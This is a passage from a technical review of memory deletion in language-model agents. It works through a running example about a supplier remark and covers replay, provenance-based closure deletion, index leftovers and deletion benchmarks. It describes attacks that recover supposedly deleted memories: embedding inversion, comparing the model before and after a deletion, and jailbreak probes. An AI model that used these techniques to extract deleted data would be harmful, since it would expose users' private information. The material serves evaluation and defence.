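Before the deletion, the assistant would retrieve the records from days 3 and 8. Afterwards it retrieves those from days 8 and 1. The never-exposed control has only these two records, and their embeddings match the assistant's because each embedding depends only on its own text. The control therefore retrieves the same records and puts them into the same model, so both agents give each possible answer with the same probability.

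In general, if the embedding function is $\phi$ and the message at step $t$ is $x_t$, such a memory is a union of separate entries, and taking one out leaves the union of the others:

$$M_T = \bigcup_{t=1}^{T} \{(t, x_t, \phi(x_t))\}, \qquad M_T \setminus \{(\tau, x_\tau, \phi(x_\tau))\} = M_T^{-z}$$

Here $\tau$ is the step at which $z$ arrived as the message $x_\tau$. This is Cao and Yang's subtraction with a union in place of a sum.

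The argument predates language agents. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new case by looking up the most similar stored cases, and Ginart and colleagues call deletion from it trivial. Guo and colleagues say it takes constant time, with $\epsilon = 0$. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes a system closer to a language agent, an image model that stays frozen while new examples go only into an external cache. Deleting a cache entry removes its contribution, though the paper does not call this unlearning, because the example never shaped the weights. That terminology seems right, but the distinction makes no difference to a user who wants the example gone.

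Exact deletion doesn't keep the deletion secret. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested an attack that tries to tell deleted records from others. The attack did no better than chance when the attacker had only the new model. When the attacker also had the old model, after a single deletion, it ranked the deleted record above another record 99.98% of the time. With a flat store, anyone who compares a backup from day 9 with the store on day 10 can read the deleted remark. If the software numbers its records and leaves a gap at number 2, the new store alone shows that something is missing, and strictly speaking the deletion is no longer exact.

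### How the Norvik case breaks the argument

The plain assistant had frozen weights and independent records, wrote nothing because of the remark, and started each session empty. Real assistants can lack any of these properties.

If the provider fine-tunes the model on the firm's conversations on day 6, the weights will depend on the remark, and erasing the record won't change them. *Models Designed to Forget* makes the same point about image classifiers whose training examples feed both the weights and a retrieval memory. Exact deletion would require restoring the weights from day 5 and repeating the fine-tuning without the remark, as in the slicing method of Bourtoule and colleagues. Any method that takes less computation is subject to the relearning problem.

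Deleting a record may also fail to undo its effect on other records. Perhaps the user called Norvik the firm's preferred supplier on day 1, and on day 3 a remark contradicted this, so the software overwrote the old record with the new one. Deleting the day-3 record then leaves nothing about Norvik, whereas the never-exposed control still lists it as the preferred supplier. A store with a size limit can cause the same problem if saving the remark pushed out the oldest record.

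The summary from day 5 is harder to handle because it also covers a week of other business. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) warns that deleting everything derived from a record breaks items that also depend on other records. The paper's method counts the sources of each derived item and can mark shared items as outdated. Exact deletion, though, requires the summary that the agent would have written without the remark.

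The software may be unable to work out what the summary would have said without the deleted remark. Suppose the summary contains only the words "avoid Norvik". In one possible history, the legal dispute was the sole reason. In another, the user also complained on day 4 that Norvik always delivers late. Both histories lead to the same summary, but without the remark about the dispute, the rule would disappear in the first and stay in the second. This is the problem of {3, 5} and {3, 9} in a different form. If the software has kept the original messages, it can write a new summary from the ones that remain. If it discarded them after summarising, it is attempting forget-only unlearning, and no method can tell it which history occurred.

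The never-exposed control also has a purchasing plan, quite possibly with Norvik in it. No combination of deletions turns the existing plan from day 7 into that one, so somebody has to write it.

Finally, the user might make the request while the conversation from day 3 is still open. The remark is then in the context window and the key-value cache, and the model has drawn on it in everything it has written since.

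### Replaying the history without the item

The general remedy is replay: restore the agent to its state before it saw the item, then rerun what followed without it. Yao and colleagues worked out when this is exact and how much it must cost. They describe a running agent as a function $F$ that turns the previous state and a new observation into the next state:

$$S_t = F(S_{t-1}, o_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T$$

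An observation $o_t$ is anything that comes from outside the agent, such as a user's message or the result of a tool call. The item $z$ first arrives at step $\tau$, as part of $o_\tau$. The control receives the same observations, except that $o_\tau$ lacks $z$. If the user's message on day 3 contained both $z$ and a request for printer toner, the control still receives the request.

Yao and colleagues count text loaded from long-term memory as an observation. For the Norvik case, it is safer to treat external memory as part of the state, as above. Otherwise the old summary would return on day 7 as a recorded observation, along with the remark.

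The two agents are identical up to step $\tau - 1$, because they start in the same state and receive the same observations, and the same state and observation always produce the same next state. So if the software saved the states up to that step, it already has the control's first $\tau - 1$ states and can reuse the last one.

The remark may have influenced anything produced from step $\tau$ on, because each step reads the whole previous state, which now contains the remark or something computed from it. A note about office hours that the assistant wrote on day 6 may have nothing to do with Norvik, but to certify this, someone would have to trace which parts of the state influenced which words. Yao and colleagues assume that nobody can. They conclude that only the items produced before step $\tau$ can be certified as clean, though many of the later ones may be clean too.

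The assumption looks too pessimistic for an agent that starts fresh sessions and loads a few records at a time. If the log for day 6 shows that the agent retrieved neither the remark nor anything derived from it, the model didn't process the remark that day. Deleting a record that ranked below the top two doesn't change which two are retrieved. One would still have to check that no rewritten item, such as a new summary, would have ranked in the top two. With good logs, some days could pass both checks.

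The replay theorem itself has a short proof. The software restores $S_{\tau-1}$, feeds in the observations from step $\tau$ onward with $z$ taken out, and runs $F$ each time. The replayed agent and the control start from the same state, receive the same inputs and follow the same function, so they reach the same final state. Replay covers the steps from $\tau$ to $T$, which makes

$$T - \tau + 1$$

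steps in all. Treat each day of the Norvik example as one step, with the deletion request arriving at the end of day 10. The user mentioned the dispute at step 3, so the software has to rerun steps 3 to 10, which is 8 steps. Had the user mentioned it at step 9, only steps 9 and 10 would be left, which is 2 steps. Starting over from an empty agent takes 10 steps in either case. Replay therefore saves a fifth of the steps for the early remark and four-fifths for the late one.

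Yao and colleagues also prove that no exact method can do better in the worst case. They assume that a method can only run $F$ or look up what the software has stored. None of the control's states after step $\tau - 1$ is in storage, and each run of $F$ produces only one of them. The count is of steps, not computing time. A replayed step can take much less time than the original because the model can process recorded text in parallel and has to generate only its own text word by word.

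Entries in the flat store never mix, so removing one gives the control's state directly. Deletion there was exact and took no reruns, which is consistent with this minimum because the proof doesn't allow a method to edit a stored state. Editing wouldn't help with an agent that mixes everything it reads, since nobody knows what to change. The minimum thus applies to agents whose later work builds on their earlier work, such as the assistant in the Norvik case.

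Yao and colleagues compare replay to sharded retraining, where the closest counterpart is the checkpoint before each slice. Agents have an advantage here because they meet each observation once, in order. Training usually passes over the same data many times, so every example influences the weights almost from the start unless someone has arranged the data in slices.

### Chance, outside effects and unrecorded results

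The proof requires $F$ to give the same result for the same inputs. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the software must either switch this off or record the random numbers and reuse them. It must also run the same model that was used originally. If the provider replaced the model on day 6, an exact replay needs the old version for days 3 to 5 and the new one after that.

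With fresh random numbers, replay can at best match the control's distribution, so Yao and colleagues relax their definition to allow future behaviour that differs by at most $\epsilon$. Even this weaker guarantee may fail if the user's decision to delete something depends on what the agent produced. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (Gupta, Jung and colleagues, 2021) reports such a failure in sharded retraining. The software assigns examples to shards at random, but people who have seen the resulting models can choose their deletions so that the remaining examples form a pattern that a new random split would hardly ever produce. Methods keep their guarantee if they use no randomness or use it only after the deletion request. Replay keeps the random choices made before the item arrived, so it could have the same weakness. For one user's purchasing notes, the effect is probably tiny.

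Actions in the outside world are a more serious problem. Suppose the assistant sent the orders to the two other suppliers on day 8. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only if the agent has done nothing irreversible since step $\tau$. Yao and colleagues simulate such actions during replay, which prevents duplicate orders but doesn't undo those already sent.

Exact deletion may not be desirable at that point. If the control would have ordered from Norvik, its memory would contain a record of that order. An assistant restored to this state would have a record of an order nobody placed and no record of the goods actually on their way. A sensible operator would keep the true order records, even though they show the influence of the deleted remark and so make the deletion inexact.

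The proof also requires that the observations after step $\tau$ be those the control would have received. Tool results often violate this. On day 7, the replayed assistant no longer has a reason to avoid Norvik and may look up its prices. The original run never did, so there is no recorded result to return. A test environment restored from a saved copy can answer this request, but a supplier's live website can only give the prices of day 10.

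### When the user would have written something else

A person's messages are harder to replay than a website's responses. If the user answered the plan on day 7 with "good, split it evenly between the two", the replayed plan may name three suppliers, and the recorded answer would no longer make sense. If the user instead wrote "good that you left Norvik out", replaying that message puts part of the deleted remark back into the memory. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover human messages that would have been different without the deleted data. In a conversation, most messages respond to the one before. The eight steps in the Norvik example therefore give an exact result only if nothing the user wrote from day 4 to day 10 depended on the remark or on what the assistant did with it.

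One response is to keep the user's messages fixed and disclose that choice. Xu and colleagues, in their survey of unlearning, recommend holding other inputs fixed where feasible and specifying which events can be replayed. This has a precedent in the work on weights. The definition that Gupta and colleagues use allows people to add and delete data in response to published models, then compares the result with retraining on whatever data remain. It doesn't account for what those people would have contributed if the deleted example had never existed. By that convention, a replay with fixed messages counts as exact.

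*Forget Unlearning* (2022) describes a gap in the convention for trained models. If later requests depend on earlier versions of the model, they can carry information about a deleted record. An observer who knows how the requester behaves can then identify the record from the model released after the record was deleted. A user's reply to a plan without Norvik can also carry information about a deleted record.

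The software could instead stop the replay at the first message that might have been different and ask the user how to continue. This loses some of the later work but doesn't invent any user replies. The software could also have a language model write the replies the user would have given. That would be approximate deletion with no bound on the error, because the invented replies can't be checked.

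A more realistic replay wouldn't necessarily serve the user better. The firm would have had its legal dispute whether or not the user mentioned it on day 3. If the user had seen a plan with Norvik in it on day 7, they would very likely have objected and explained why, so the never-exposed control would have learned about the dispute anyway. Holding the messages fixed prevents this, which makes the less realistic control the better standard for someone who wants the remark gone. The theorem fits better where no human takes part, as when an agent reads a planted instruction on a web page and then works alone with tools whose results the software can reproduce.

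## Copies of a deleted memory in summaries, notes and indexes

Replay makes a deletion exact by rerunning everything that followed the deleted item. Most memory software uses a simpler method, searching for entries that contain the information and erasing them. This works only if the search finds every entry, and one remark can end up in many places.

### How one remark becomes many stored items

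Memory software usually gives each batch of new messages to a language model, along with related older memories, and stores what the model writes. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, ran this process on 128 sessions of long conversations. A small model turned 2,795 messages into 967 summaries and extracted facts. The researchers had planted invented secrets, such as a door code, in 35 of the messages, and the model copied the exact secret from 14 of them into a summary or extracted fact. A larger model, with seven billion weights, did so for 60 of 71 secrets.

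Besides the day-3 message, the summary and the purchasing plan, the software in the Norvik case might store an extracted fact about the dispute and a linked note about the firm's suppliers, each with its own embedding. It might also keep a log of changes. Ameur and colleagues found that when Mem0, an open-source memory program, deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table. In a small test involving three secrets, they searched Mem0 for memories about two topics and deleted every match. Afterwards, no live memory mentioned any of the secrets, but all three were still in the files on disk.

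Search indexes can also keep the embedding of a deleted memory. Comparing a request with millions of embeddings would take too long, so many databases link each embedding to some of its neighbours and search by moving along the links. Because removing an embedding would break the paths through it, the software often just marks it as deleted and hides it from the results.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Vectors*, stored 5,000 Wikipedia articles in the database ChromaDB and deleted 500 with its normal delete command. The database no longer returned them, but the researchers could still read all 500 embeddings from the index file, practically unchanged. The graph index they tested in another program, FAISS, has no delete command. They couldn't read the files of a third program, Weaviate, but its disk use grew after the deletion, which is indirect evidence that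 the embeddings stayed. Rebuilding an index removes deleted embeddings from the live copy but not from earlier backups.

Searches also keep passing through entries marked as deleted, which can change their results. For requests very close to the deleted entries, 95% of the result lists differed from those after a true deletion, though the figure would probably be lower for ordinary requests. The argument that deletion from a flat store is exact holds for software that compares a request with every record, but may fail for an index of this kind.

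### How much text an embedding reveals

A leftover embedding can expose a deleted memory because it can sometimes be turned back into text. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023) introduced a method for this called Vec2Text. One model guesses a text from the embedding. The attacker then computes the embedding of the guess, and a second model uses the difference between the two embeddings to improve the guess. After repeated corrections, the method recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly, and the remark about Norvik is shorter than 32 tokens.

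Recovery is less complete when the texts differ from those the attack was trained on. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested the method on commercial embedding models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. They recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones word for word from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have helped with the health-related texts. For a Mistral model, the figures were 18.5% and 31.6%.

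Chakraborttii and colleagues got mixed results from deleted embeddings of longer texts. They recovered 46.4% of place names and 25.5% of people's names from short biographies, but only 6.2% of organisations' names. They recovered almost nothing from real intensive-care notes until they trained the attack on medical text. An attacker might therefore learn from the day-3 embedding that there was a legal dispute without learning that it involved Norvik.

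Someone who already suspects Norvik can more easily compute embeddings of likely sentences and see which is closest to the leftover one. Ameur and colleagues tested this by mixing each true sentence with 99 decoys that had different numbers and names. The method picked out the true sentence for 26 of 35 secrets. Such attacks require access to the stored embeddings, which a person chatting with the agent doesn't have. According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), known reconstruction attacks also need either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Anyone can buy access to a commercial embedding model.

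### Deleting the record but not the summary

Text in a summary is easier to get at, because the agent itself will retrieve it. Chen and colleagues hid artificial codes, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in chat histories and let an agent build its memory from them. They then applied one of five deletion modes and asked the agent for the code directly, indirectly and with a jailbreak prompt. These are the results for the model Gemma 3 12B when the memory held summaries of key personal facts:

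| Deletion mode | Raw text | Summary | Codes still recoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Unchanged | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw text only | Code removed, old embedding kept | Unchanged | 21% |
| Raw text, then a new summary | Code removed, new embedding | Rewritten from the cleaned text | 0% |
| Full purge | Code removed, new embedding | Code removed, new embedding | 0% |
| Redaction | Code replaced by a marker, new embedding | Code replaced by a marker, new embedding | 0% |

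With GPT-4o-mini, 22% of the codes survived when the software cleaned only the raw text, and none survived when it also treated the summary.

After the raw text was cleaned, about 21% of the codes remained, the same share as in the control, so the deletion achieved nothing for these memories. The other codes were missing because the summaries had never included them. In a larger test with 500 histories and no deletions, storing key facts instead of raw messages cut the share of codes an attacker could extract from 73% to 29% on Gemma.

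Summaries lose random codes unusually easily. As summaries got shorter, Gemma's answers contained fewer facts that depend on exact wording, but almost as many facts that can be reworded. A legal dispute with a supplier can be described in many ways, so a summary would be more likely to keep it.

The deletion test found no failures in 50 histories, but so small a sample is compatible with a true failure rate of several per cent. The software was also given the exact string to remove. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that matching exact strings can't detect a paraphrase, and that they did not test what remains in embeddings or caches.

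### When the user asks in conversation

Users usually make a request like "forget what I told you about my address" rather than giving an exact string, so the system has to work out what to delete. Xie and colleagues test this with BEMULA, a benchmark of 50 synthetic dialogues containing 135 forget requests. Each dialogue has a control version in which small talk replaces the requests. A system gets credit for forgetting a fact only if it could answer the same question about that fact in the control, so a system that never stored the fact gets none.

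To pass a request, a system must stop revealing the information, even under five kinds of attack. It must also be able to learn a new fact of the same kind and still answer three questions about unrelated facts. Xie and colleagues tested six memory systems with up to three language models each, as well as models that had the whole dialogue in their context window. None passed more than 2 of the 135 requests (1.5%), and most passed none.

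A single error fails the whole request, so this rate understates how well the systems do on any one task. They still did poorly when asked directly about a deleted fact, handling 7% to 41% of the questions correctly, depending on the memory system and the language model.

Often, a request to forget left the existing memories unchanged. The simplest system saves every message, including the request, so "please forget that I had a physical examination in December 2024" adds another copy of the fact. SimpleMem turns messages into notes once and never edits the notes. LightMem revises its notes only in a separate process outside the conversation. Mem0 can delete memories during a conversation, but only when its own language model triggers the deletion, and with GPT-5.6-Luna it forgot correctly in 8.5% of cases. Xie and colleagues never called a delete command, so this result doesn't show how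 well Mem0's delete command works.

In other cases, an old value survived beside its replacement. For example, a user might ask the agent to forget that they like Thai restaurants and remember that they like Italian ones. With the two stronger language models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But under attack, no system kept the old value hidden in more than 30.5% of cases.

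Some systems lost information that users hadn't asked them to forget. LangMem, the only one with a removal function that works during the dialogue, kept 20% of the unrelated facts when it ran on GPT-5.6-Luna, and deleted a user's street address. Poor storage probably explains part of this, because LangMem retained only about half of the target facts in the control dialogues, where nobody had asked it to forget anything. When it ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, LangMem kept 74% of the unrelated facts. Given the whole dialogue, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash often responded that it didn't have unrelated information that was in its context window.

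BEMULA is thus mainly evidence about how systems handle requests. Most of them failed before it mattered whether they could find every copy.

### When the software receives an explicit command

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) describes ForgetEval, a benchmark that tests memory software without a conversation. It gives the software direct commands to replace a fact, release it or purge everything that matches an identifier. The software then retrieves ten memories for a test question. The software passes if those memories contain all the required wording and none of the forbidden wording.

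Two stores passed more than 99% of 1,000 cases generated from templates, and Mem0 passed 89%. Without a language model, the same three stores passed 63% to 68% of 385 harder cases. A fourth store, MemPalace, cannot delete anything and passed none.

In the harder cases, a command can match too much or too little. An instruction to purge alice@x may also remove alice.smith@x, and Mem0 handled only 12 of 39 such cases correctly. When the command and the record spelled an identifier differently, two of the stores handled only 2 of 38 cases correctly. All three failed every case in which one record held two facts and only one had to be deleted. Two of them had no built-in way to edit part of a record. The third, Lethe, had one but passed such cases only with the help of a language model.

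Having a language model choose the records at deletion time raised the pass rate to about 92% on one store and 93% on another. Running all 385 cases this way cost about 17 cents. Yang develops Lethe, one of the two stores, and the same language model had drafted 253 of the cases. The improvement was larger on the cases written by hand, so the model's role in drafting the others is less likely to explain it. But the improvement was smaller, between 12 and 18 percentage points, on 77 cases from outside contributors.

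These pass rates are far above those in BEMULA because the software receives a clear command and has much less to get right. ForgetEval also checks only what a search returns, not the files on disk. One comparison is still relevant to derived memories. Mem0 passed 68% of the harder cases when it stored facts as given, but 44% when its language model processed each new fact first. Yang attributes the drop to Mem0's tendency to link new facts to old ones and keep both.

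### Closure deletion

Instead of searching for copies after the fact, software can record where each item came from when it writes the item. A record of which items came from which others is called provenance. Closure deletion erases a record together with every item that provenance traces back to it. Ameur and colleagues define the set to erase for an item $z$ as

$$Cl(z) = \{z\} \cup \{o : z \in Anc(o)\}$$

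where $Anc(o)$ contains everything that went into $o$, directly or through other items.

For the Norvik example, suppose the provenance looks like this on day 10:

| Item | Written from | In the closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Day-1 record: the office closes at six | User's message | No |
| Day-3 record: avoid Norvik because of a legal dispute | User's message | Yes |
| Day-5 summary | Records from days 1 and 3 | Yes |
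| Day-7 purchasing plan | Day-7 request, day-3 record, day-5 summary | Yes |
| Day-8 record: deliveries go to the back door | User's message | No |

The software starts with the day-3 record and adds everything written directly from it: its embedding, the summary and the plan. It then does the same for those items, which adds the embeddings of the summary and the plan. It stops there because nothing else depends on these items. A search for "Norvik" would have missed the plan, which doesn't mention the name.

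The summary also contains the office hours, which the user never asked to delete. Deleting the whole summary is the simplest choice, and the office hours would remain in the day-1 record. But if the software had discarded its raw records after summarising them, deleting the summary would erase the office hours for good.

If a summary includes a deleted memory, marking the summary as stale keeps it out of future searches but leaves its text in storage, which isn't enough for a user who cares about privacy.

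To rebuild the summary, the model writes a new one from the day-1 record alone. Saleh and colleagues do this in AfterDeleteBench, and treat the result as an idealised upper bound because their provenance is complete. The software should not keep the old summary just because it has another source. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) describes an earlier policy that keeps any derived item with at least one untouched source, which would leave the summary in place with the remark about Norvik still in it.

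*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) combines these options. Its software first makes the whole closure unavailable to the agent. It then rebuilds what it can in order of dependence, so the summary comes before the plan, and restores only items that pass a set of checks. If the provenance is complete, this guarantees that the agent can't use anything affected by the deletion. Six existing memory systems, running their usual procedures, left roughly 70% to 90% of the affected items available after a deletion.

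Rebuilding was often impossible. When Zhao and colleagues tried every feasible rebuild after deletions, they restored 24.6% of the candidates on a set of tool-use tasks and 5.5% on a set of long memory tasks. Many items in the second set could not be produced without the deleted source.

Software can save work by rebuilding direct descendants first, then rebuilding their own descendants only where the new version differs from the old. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* includes this policy in its comparison. If the new summary were identical to the old one, anything written from the summary alone could stay. The Norvik plan would still need rebuilding because the model read the day-3 record itself when writing it. Language models seldom write the same text twice, so this shortcut probably helps most with items that a fixed program computes.

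Unlike replay, closure deletion can't restore an older record that the software overwrote because of the day-3 remark, even with rebuilding.

### The cost of deleting too much

How much closure deletion erases depends on which texts count as an item's sources. Ameur and colleagues compare two rules. Under the stricter one, which they call sound, an item's sources are everything in the model's context when it wrote the item. Any item outside the closure was therefore written with neither the deleted message nor anything derived from it in the context. The looser rule counts only the three texts in the context whose embeddings are closest to the new item's.

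With the larger model, the looser rule left the topic of 13 of the 71 secrets readable after deletion, and the sound rule left none. But in the earlier run with 35 secrets, the sound rule erased 526 items, most of which presumably had nothing to do with any secret, while the looser rule erased 56.

The reason is simple arithmetic. An item that depends on $f$ messages survives only if the user deletes none of them. If users delete a random share $p$ of all messages, then

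$$P(\text{item survives}) \approx (1-p)^f$$

With $p = 0.01$, an item that depends on 4 messages has a 96% chance of surviving, while one that depends on 100 has a 37% chance. Summaries easily come to depend on that many messages because the model reads older summaries while writing new ones, so each new summary also depends on the sources of the older ones. In the runs with the larger model, a derived memory depended on about 180 messages on average, and deleting 1% of the messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories.

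The loss fell to 3.8% when the model extracted facts from four messages at a time, without seeing older memories. Even before any deletion, the agent answered questions better from these facts than from the summaries. But models working from short excerpts tend to copy secrets word for word more often, which makes deleting the copies more important.

Rebuilding the affected summaries can also limit the damage from a deletion. After the 1% deletion, a score for the agent's answers fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 once the model had rewritten those summaries. The rewriting took 19 minutes for 169 sessions, and it worked because the software had kept the raw messages.

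Closure deletion in a live database doesn't reach backups, so Ameur and colleagues add encryption. Their software computes each item's key from the keys of its sources. Destroying the key of the day-3 record would make the summary and the plan unreadable, even in a backup from day 9. In their test, an attacker with every file and all current keys recovered none of the 71 secrets. When each item had an independent key, the attacker recovered 67, mostly from the model's own summaries and facts. The protection fails if someone copied the keys or the readable text before the deletion.

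### Missing links and repeated remarks

All of this relies on good provenance. Zhao and colleagues removed provenance links at random and repeated their deletions. With 1% of the links missing, 17.7% of the affected items stayed available to the agent, and with 5% missing, 61.8% did. A missing link early in a chain hides everything after it, and these figures are roughly what one would expect if finding each item required about twenty intact links.

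Ding and colleagues point out that a system that condenses its memories without recording their sources has already lost the links that a deletion would need to follow. A link can also go unrecorded when an agent reads its own notes with a general tool, such as a file viewer, that the memory software doesn't monitor. If the Norvik assistant opened the day-5 summary this way before writing the plan, the plan would have no recorded link to the summary.

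The software then has to search for similar text instead, which works badly for paraphrases and would probably miss the purchasing plan. A language model might recognise the plan's connection to the dispute, but it could also select plans that leave Norvik out because of its prices.

Even perfect provenance misses information that the user has repeated in a separate message. Suppose the user wrote on day 6, "No orders to Norvik until the lawyers are done." This message is a new source and not a descendant of the day-3 record, so closure deletion doesn't delete it. The assistant would still have a record of the dispute on day 11, although it had deleted everything it wrote from the day-3 remark. To prevent this, the software would have to recognise that "that memory" covers both messages, or ask the user whether it does.

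## Testing whether a deleted memory still influences an agent

Provenance records and searches can both miss copies, so a tester can also compare the agent's behaviour with that of a matched agent that never received the information. If the two behave differently, the deletion was incomplete, even if nobody can find a surviving copy.

### The difference from a never-exposed control

Residual influence is a difference in behaviour from the never-exposed control that remains after deletion. For any yes-or-no event $B$, such as mentioning a legal dispute or choosing a supplier other than Norvik, it is

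$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{exposed, then deleted}) - P(B \mid \text{never exposed})$$

To estimate it, the tester prepares $N$ matched pairs of agents. Let $R_i^{E}$ be 1 if the event occurs with the exposed agent of pair $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $R_i^{N}$ be the same for its control. The estimate is the average difference:

$$\hat\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(R_i^{E} - R_i^{N}\right)$$

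When the event is a correct answer about the deleted information, this is recovery of that information after exposure and deletion minus recovery without exposure. The relearning test for weights uses the same subtraction.

An experiment in *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?* (Ramesh, 2026) shows why a deletion test needs a comparison with a model that never stored the records. Ramesh deleted records from the stored keys and values of a Gemma 3 model with four billion weights, then asked 18 questions about them, 200 times each. A question counted as leaking if any of its 200 answers contained the exact phrase. Three questions leaked, but the same three leaked when the model had never stored the records, presumably because it could guess the answers. Without that comparison, the deletion would have appeared to have partly failed. When Ramesh left the records in place and told the model to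 forget them, all 18 questions leaked.

A control can also expose a problem when the agent reveals nothing. In a set of longer conversations, Ramesh's edit made the deleted answers less likely than in the control, much as BLADE did with forgotten answers in weights. Someone with a reference model could notice a suspiciously improbable answer. An attack based on answer probabilities could distinguish edited memories from memories that had never held the record. It did better than chance on each of 16 records analyzed separately, but pooling their scores hid most of the difference.

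Commercial assistants are harder to test this way. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, told five of them invented personal details, deleted everything through the official controls and asked again 48 hours later. In one condition, ChatGPT still gave the right detail in 26.7% of its answers to direct questions. The researchers chose rare details to make guessing unlikely, but they don't describe a control account that was never given those details. A lucky guess is a very unlikely explanation for the ulcerative colitis that ChatGPT disclosed, but it might explain some of the more ordinary details, such as the job promotion that Copilot disclosed.

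The opposite mistake is to credit the deletion when an agent shows no sign of the memory for some other reason. BEMULA's control dialogues rule out one such reason, that the system never stored the fact. But agents can also ignore facts they have stored. In *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents retrieved memories that included the correct value in 55 of the harder test cases but acted on it in only 30 of them. Adding a third agent that keeps the memory therefore makes the test more informative, because it shows how large an effect the questions can detect.

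### AfterDeleteBench: paired agents and invented secrets

Saleh and colleagues' AfterDeleteBench compares an agent exposed to a secret code with a control that never saw it. For each of 200 invented user profiles, the exposed agent receives a message containing the code. The memory software writes a summary and then deletes the message. The control receives a neutral message, which goes through the same summarising and deletion. Both agents have the same background records and model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each gets one direct question asking for the code, and only an exact answer counts.

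The exposed agents gave the secret in 136 of 200 cases and the controls in none, a gap of 0.680 (95% interval 0.615 to 0.745). On a second set of 200 profiles, with new templates and vocabulary, the gap was 0.640 (0.575 to 0.705), and the controls again never gave the secret. Zero successes in 200 attempts are compatible with a true guessing rate of up to about 1.8%, which is far too low to explain the gaps.

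The experiment's design guarantees part of this result, because the software makes summaries by joining the source messages word for word and puts all the remaining memory into the model's prompt. The prompt therefore still contained the exact secret when the model was asked about it. The experiment does show that a model will often repeat a surviving copy when asked, and that having that copy in the prompt caused the disclosure. After deletion, agents without summaries revealed nothing, and neither did agents whose software used closure deletion, as expected with complete provenance. The experiment doesn't show how often a real summary would preserve a secret. The tests with model-written summaries by Ameur and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues are better evidence on that question.

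In a second experiment, the memory contained no complete copy of the secret. The secret was a code made up of a region, a word and a number, and the memory held these parts in three separate records, along with a public rule for combining them. A search for the exact code would therefore have found nothing. Saleh and colleagues tested Qwen, Mistral-7B and Phi-3 on two sets of 104 pairs each. Depending on the model and the set, the exposed agents reconstructed 62% to 99% of the codes, while the controls reconstructed none. Closure deletion again reduced recovery to zero.

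This puzzle is easy because its parts are labelled and the rule is explicit. The hints in *MemCut* are more realistic because they come from ordinary messages. When Saleh and colleagues left the number out of memory, no agent reconstructed a full code, but the replies still contained the region in 69 to 104 of the 104 cases. An agent can therefore score zero on the main measure and still leak partial information.

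The size of the gaps is hard to interpret because the benchmark has no agent that keeps the original message. On one set, Qwen gave the code in 54% of cases when memory held it in full and in 82% when memory held only the parts. The code was at least as available when memory held it in full, so the way the model handled the prompt must explain some of the difference.

### Disclosures the scoring missed, and answers written back

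The scoring program missed some disclosures because the original prompt asked for the secret inside a nested data structure, while the program read only the top level. With this prompt, Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero on one set of 104 profiles, although 77 and 78 of their raw replies contained the secret. When the requested format matched the scoring program, their recovery rates were 72% and 75%. Anyone running such a test should keep the raw replies.

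Asking about a deleted memory can also restore it if the agent saves its own answer. In a separate test of this, Saleh and colleagues made three copies of each agent that had just revealed a secret. One copy saved the answer to memory, one saved nothing, and one tried to save it but a filter blocked the write. They then asked for the secret again in a new session without the earlier conversation.

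Qwen gave the secret in 64 of 76 new sessions when it had saved nothing and in all 76 when it had saved the answer. On the other set, saving the answer raised the count from 58 to 69 of 75. Saving had no consistent effect on Mistral or Phi-3. The filter gave the same results as saving nothing, because it stops new copies but leaves the old summary in place.

The scoring format could reverse the measured effect. With the old format, saving the answer seemed to lower Qwen's recovery from 72 to 55 of 76, although every raw reply contained the secret.

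### When the session continues after the deletion

AfterDeleteBench's agents answer from what is left in external memory, whereas Yao and colleagues studied agents in the middle of a session. Each test session begins normally, and then the target arrives from long-term memory or in the result of a tool call. The model uses it in an answer and, in some tests, a summary or a plan. The researchers copied the session at this point, including its key-value cache, and applied a different forgetting method to each copy. The control was a full reset, which reruns the session from the beginning without the target.

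They ran 280 such sessions, drawn from three existing benchmarks, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. The table also gives results from smaller tests with six probing questions and with a revoked preference:

| Method | Leaks in a later task, across benchmarks | Leaks to at least one of six probes | Avoids the provider that the revoked preference excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing deleted | 86–100% | 100% | 100% |
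| Record deleted from memory | 86–100% | Not reported | 100% |
| Instruction to forget | 0–72% | 100% | 100% |
| Source text removed from the session | 39–94% | 73–97% | 80% |
| Replay | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Full reset (control) | 0% | 0% | 32% |

Deleting the record changed nothing on any of the three benchmarks. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the agent had already loaded the record into its session and kept working from that session, which the deletion did not change. The result applies to a user who asks for a deletion and continues in the same conversation. Ohrimenko gives an example from Copilot in which a user removed a fact from the saved memories and asked the assistant to forget it, but a later reply still referred to the fact because it remained in the chat history.

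A fresh session that reads only the store is different because deleting the record does remove one route by which the information reached the model, and any remaining influence has to come from derived copies in the store. The leak rates in the table are therefore not estimates of what the Norvik assistant would do in a new conversation on day 11.

Instructing the agent to forget reduced leaks from 97% to zero on one benchmark, but only because the later tasks there never called for the target. Yao and colleagues then tested 30 sessions from each benchmark with six probes, including a direct question, a request to list what the agent knew and a sentence to complete. At least one probe revealed the target in every session. Asking what the agent had been told to forget was enough in 87% to 100% of sessions.

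The researchers also ran every probe on the control, which had nothing to leak, and dropped any that reported a leak there. One of the dropped probes was a language model acting as judge, which reported leaks in 34% of the control sessions. Without the control, those false alarms would have counted as failures of the forgetting methods.

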